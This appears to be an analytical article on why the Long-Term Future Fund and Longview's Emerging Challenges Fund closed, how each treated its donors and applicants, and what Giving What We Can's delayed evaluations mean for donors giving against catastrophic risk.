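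EA Funds hired Lowe Lundin, who used to lead AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, as the fund's full-time head. EA Funds plans to copy the success of its Animal Welfare Fund, which raised significant sums after it appointed a full-time leader. Lundin argues that the field has many programmes for training people but few ways to start the organisations that would employ them, and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens.

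From 2017 until its closure, the old fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. At that size, the $0.9 million seed grant would pay for about 21 grants. Lundin expects most of the fund's grants to achieve little and an occasional great success to justify the rest. If one grant in fifty is a great success, the chance of at least one among the first 21 is

1 − 0.98^21 ≈ 35%

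Donors therefore can't learn much from the first year's results, however good the managers are. They can learn more from how quickly the fund replies to applicants and how well it explains its choices. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on both, with the first due before the end of 2026, and asks donors to judge the fund by those reports rather than its launch announcement.

Some of the new fund's seed money came from people who wanted to reduce the risk of pandemics or nuclear war, so its narrower scope raises a small question about donor intent. Few donors should have been surprised, because the old fund had mostly supported AI work in recent years. The managers could resolve the question by using some of the other $2.8 million to reduce pandemic and nuclear risks.

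### Why Longview closed the Emerging Challenges Fund

Longview Philanthropy had a simpler reason for closing its fund. According to its *Emerging Challenges Fund*, running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention, and Longview's comparative advantage is in advising major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors since August 2022.

Figures from an appeal less than a year earlier support this. Longview Philanthropy reported that 2,171 donors gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Longview directed more than $50 million that year, so the fund accounted for at most 3% of it. A client who gives $1 million a year, the minimum for Longview's advice, gives as much as about 1,450 of the fund's average donors combined.

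Suppose closing the fund means that half of the $1.5 million never reaches work on catastrophic risk. Longview could replace the lost $750,000 with a single new client, but the fund favoured groups that benefit from having many supporters, and one client wouldn't give them that.

The two closures differed in how they treated the people affected:

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
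|---|---|---|
| Last gifts | The fund no longer takes gifts directly. | Gifts already in progress counted if they arrived by 30 September 2026. |
| Remaining money | The old managers allocate about three quarters, and the new fund gets the rest. | Longview makes one final round of grants. |
| Applicants | The managers shared applications where they had permission, and promised a decision on those still open. | The notice doesn't mention applicants or current grantees. |
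| Recurring gifts | The closing post doesn't mention them. | Giving What We Can contacts each donor who gives through it. |
| Final report | The closing post doesn't promise one. | Longview promised one for late 2026. |
| Suggested alternative | The Transformative AI Fund, which had no record yet | The Risks and Resilience Fund, which Longview had "not evaluated in depth" |

The Long-Term Future Fund took better care of its applicants than Longview did, but Longview gave its donors clearer instructions. Even so, applicants who hadn't let the Long-Term Future Fund share their proposals had only eleven days after the announcement to apply to the first Lightcone Commons round themselves. Later rounds were planned about every three months.

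Neither fund said that its marginal grants had become poor. Parikh expected to spend the balance without lowering the bar much, and Longview said it was proud of the fund's work. Both decisions rested mainly on what the managers could do with their time, and neither announcement included a comparison of the fund's next dollar with anyone else's. Neither closure is therefore evidence that small grants against existential risk have stopped being worthwhile.

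### The referral to Giving What We Can

Longview was right to admit how little it had checked its suggested alternative, Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund. The suggestion was also circular, because that fund had split its money between the two funds that were closing. In the first seven months of 2026 it sent each of them about $128,000 and £54,000, plus smaller sums in euros, according to Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*.

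Townsend (2023) disclosed in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* that Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants, and written the fund's public communications. Giving What We Can stopped writing the communications during the evaluation to reduce the conflict of interest. It later recommended the fund, and when the fund closed, its managers sent donors back to Giving What We Can.

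A donor who followed Longview's suggestion in September would, oddly, have given to the two closing funds, because Giving What We Can was still passing on everything it received before October for their final rounds. It argued that both funds still had the staff to use the money well. A gift made from October on would probably wait, at least in part, for new evaluations.

Giving What We Can wanted to complete several evaluations in 2026, but only one of eight evaluators was ready, so it could start only one evaluation, that of Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. The evaluation was due by December. On 3 November the Giving What We Can website still described it as under way, and no result seems to have appeared by 5 December.

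Giving What We Can's recommendations had also rested on old work. It evaluated both closing funds in 2023, and its *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* covers only global health and wellbeing. According to Townsend's report, it planned to evaluate a third fund, Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, in 2024. That would have left donors with another fund to give to, but Giving What We Can still hadn't done the evaluation when the two funds closed.

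A gift made in October 2026 could wait six to nine months for the new evaluations to be finished, because Giving What We Can expects to return to quarterly grants from the second quarter of 2027. If money loses value at the 30% a year that Alder's managers estimated, the gift would lose 16% to 23% of its value in that time. To make up for that loss, the evaluations would have to lead to grants that do about 20% to 31% more good per dollar than the best choice available now.

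They might, because funds can differ by more than that. But the 2023 evaluation found no clear reason to prefer either the Emerging Challenges Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund for a donor's next dollar, which is why Giving What We Can splits the money equally. If the new evaluations also find no clear reason to prefer one candidate, the delay will have achieved little except some protection against a badly run fund. Giving What We Can's main argument for waiting is that donors with a range of views about which risks matter most should be able to feel confident in its choices.

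Donors who don't want to wait can choose among several funds that Giving What We Can lists but doesn't yet recommend, including the Transformative AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and the Founders Pledge fund. They also have less independent guidance than last year. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he had no time to renew his long annual list of nonprofits. His shorter update focuses on Lightcone Commons, where he is a paid evaluator.

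Giving What We Can accepts that its 2027 evaluations may not find a fund it can rely on. In that case, its researchers will consult experts and choose the recipients themselves until they find such a fund. They don't normally evaluate individual charities, and in 2023 they described their expertise in grants against catastrophic risk as limited. Donors who chose Giving What We Can's own fund because it relied on specialist grantmakers should get the chance to reconsider before the researchers start choosing recipients.
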